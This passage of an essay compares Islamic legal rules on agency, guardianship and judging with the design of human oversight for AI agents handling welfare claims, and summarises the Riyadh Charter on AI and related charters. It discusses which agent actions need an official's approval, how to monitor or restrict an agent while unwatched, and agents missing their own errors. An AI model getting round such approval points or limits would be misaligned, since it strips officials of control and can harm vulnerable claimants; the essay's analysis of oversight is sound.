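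An agent that spends four days clearing the backlog of claims might look up 40,000 records, draft 2,000 letters, close 300 claims and take money from 25 bank accounts to recover old overpayments. These kinds of act should be graded separately. Looking up records and drafting letters are routine, but taking money from a poor family's account could leave them without food, so the agent should stop and wait for an official before doing it.

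Jurists faced a similar problem with a man who appoints someone to manage all his affairs. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists reject an open-ended appointment because it is too uncertain what the agent might do. The Malikis allow it but exclude four acts unless the principal names them: divorcing the principal's wife, marrying off his virgin daughter, selling the house he lives in, and selling the slave who looks after his affairs. Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense, but the list is still a good model for human review because it covers a few acts that a reasonable man would want to decide himself, however much he trusts his agent. An official who has to approve 25 withdrawals is also more likely to read them than one who has to approve every lookup.

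The alternative is to let the agent decide when to ask, much as 'Umar let Shurayh settle whatever was clear to him. But Shurayh was a learned man who could recognise an unclear case. The driverless taxi that misread the road did not detect its error, and an agent may likewise count a family loan as income without detecting the mistake. The office should therefore decide in advance which kinds of act require the agent to stop and ask, and treat the agent's own requests for help as an extra safeguard.

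Someone also has to monitor the run, since Ibn Qudama holds a shepherd at fault if he falls asleep while the sheep wander. Instead of staying up for four nights, an official could limit what the agent can do while nobody is watching, as a shepherd pens his animals at night. If the run stops partway and she restarts it, she has to decide again, just as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy requires a slaughterer to name God again after an interruption.

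### Where jurists would disagree

Jurists are likely to disagree first about whether anyone may act on a machine's probable conclusion. Al-Razi's answer satisfies most Sunnis. Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century jurist from Cordoba who rejected analogy, held that people may act on testimony because God has commanded it. He would have asked for a text that permits relying on a score. Most modern Twelver Shi'i jurists begin from the principle that probability carries no authority without specific proof that it does. They could perhaps find that proof in the general practice of sensible people, who trust experts and reliable instruments, but they would have to argue for it.

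The category of irreversible harm is also open to dispute. Most jurists allowed armies to use the mangonel, a stone-throwing engine, against a besieged town, although its crew could not know whom a stone would hit. According to some reports, the Prophet used one at Ta'if. So classical law did not always require someone to judge each person before killing him. A jurist who defends autonomous weapons could argue that the mangonel was much less discriminating than they are. An opponent could reply that jurists tolerated it only as a necessity of siege warfare, and that it sets no precedent for cases where a soldier could have checked the target.

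Jurists may also disagree about what kind of act a benefits refusal is. If the official is only administering public money, ordinary supervision may be enough. If she is judging between the claimant and the treasury, the rules for judges apply, and a competent person would have to judge each refusal.

### The Riyadh Charter

In September 2024, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) and Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority launched the Riyadh Charter on AI, which bears on these questions. Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reports that 53 ICESCO member states approved it unanimously the following March. An academic journal reprinted it as *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

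ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for a meeting of education ministers, summarises the principles. Those on governance concern human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and ways for people to obtain redress and compensation. Under those on conduct, developers and users should be wise, responsible, competent and reliable. The paper dates from five months before the vote, so the approved articles may define these duties more precisely.

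This summary calls for human control of systems but does not require a person to approve each decision. The provision for redress and compensation also implies that some wrong decisions will take effect. This approach is closer to ultimate answerability, or to 'Umar's position, than to review of every decision. Azertag, Azerbaijan's state news agency, reports that the Charter also proposes a body to monitor AI, which might do some of the examining that 'Umar thought necessary.

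ICESCO also wanted the Charter to distinguish public from private uses of AI, and complained that existing charters do not. This would grade decisions by who makes them rather than by the harm they can do. It would treat the benefits office differently from the bank, but by itself it would not treat a refusal differently from an approval.

Like the Charter, Resolution 258 does not mention case-by-case review. Salim AlMalik, ICESCO's director-general, is connected to both documents. ICESCO (2025) reports that he chaired the committee that drafted the decisions of the Academy's session on AI. In December, ICESCO (2025) announced an agreement with the Saudi authority to put the Charter into practice, and included accountability and responsibility among its principles. The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* is similar. It calls human judgment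 irreplaceable, but describes human oversight as a way to correct errors and biases that arise.
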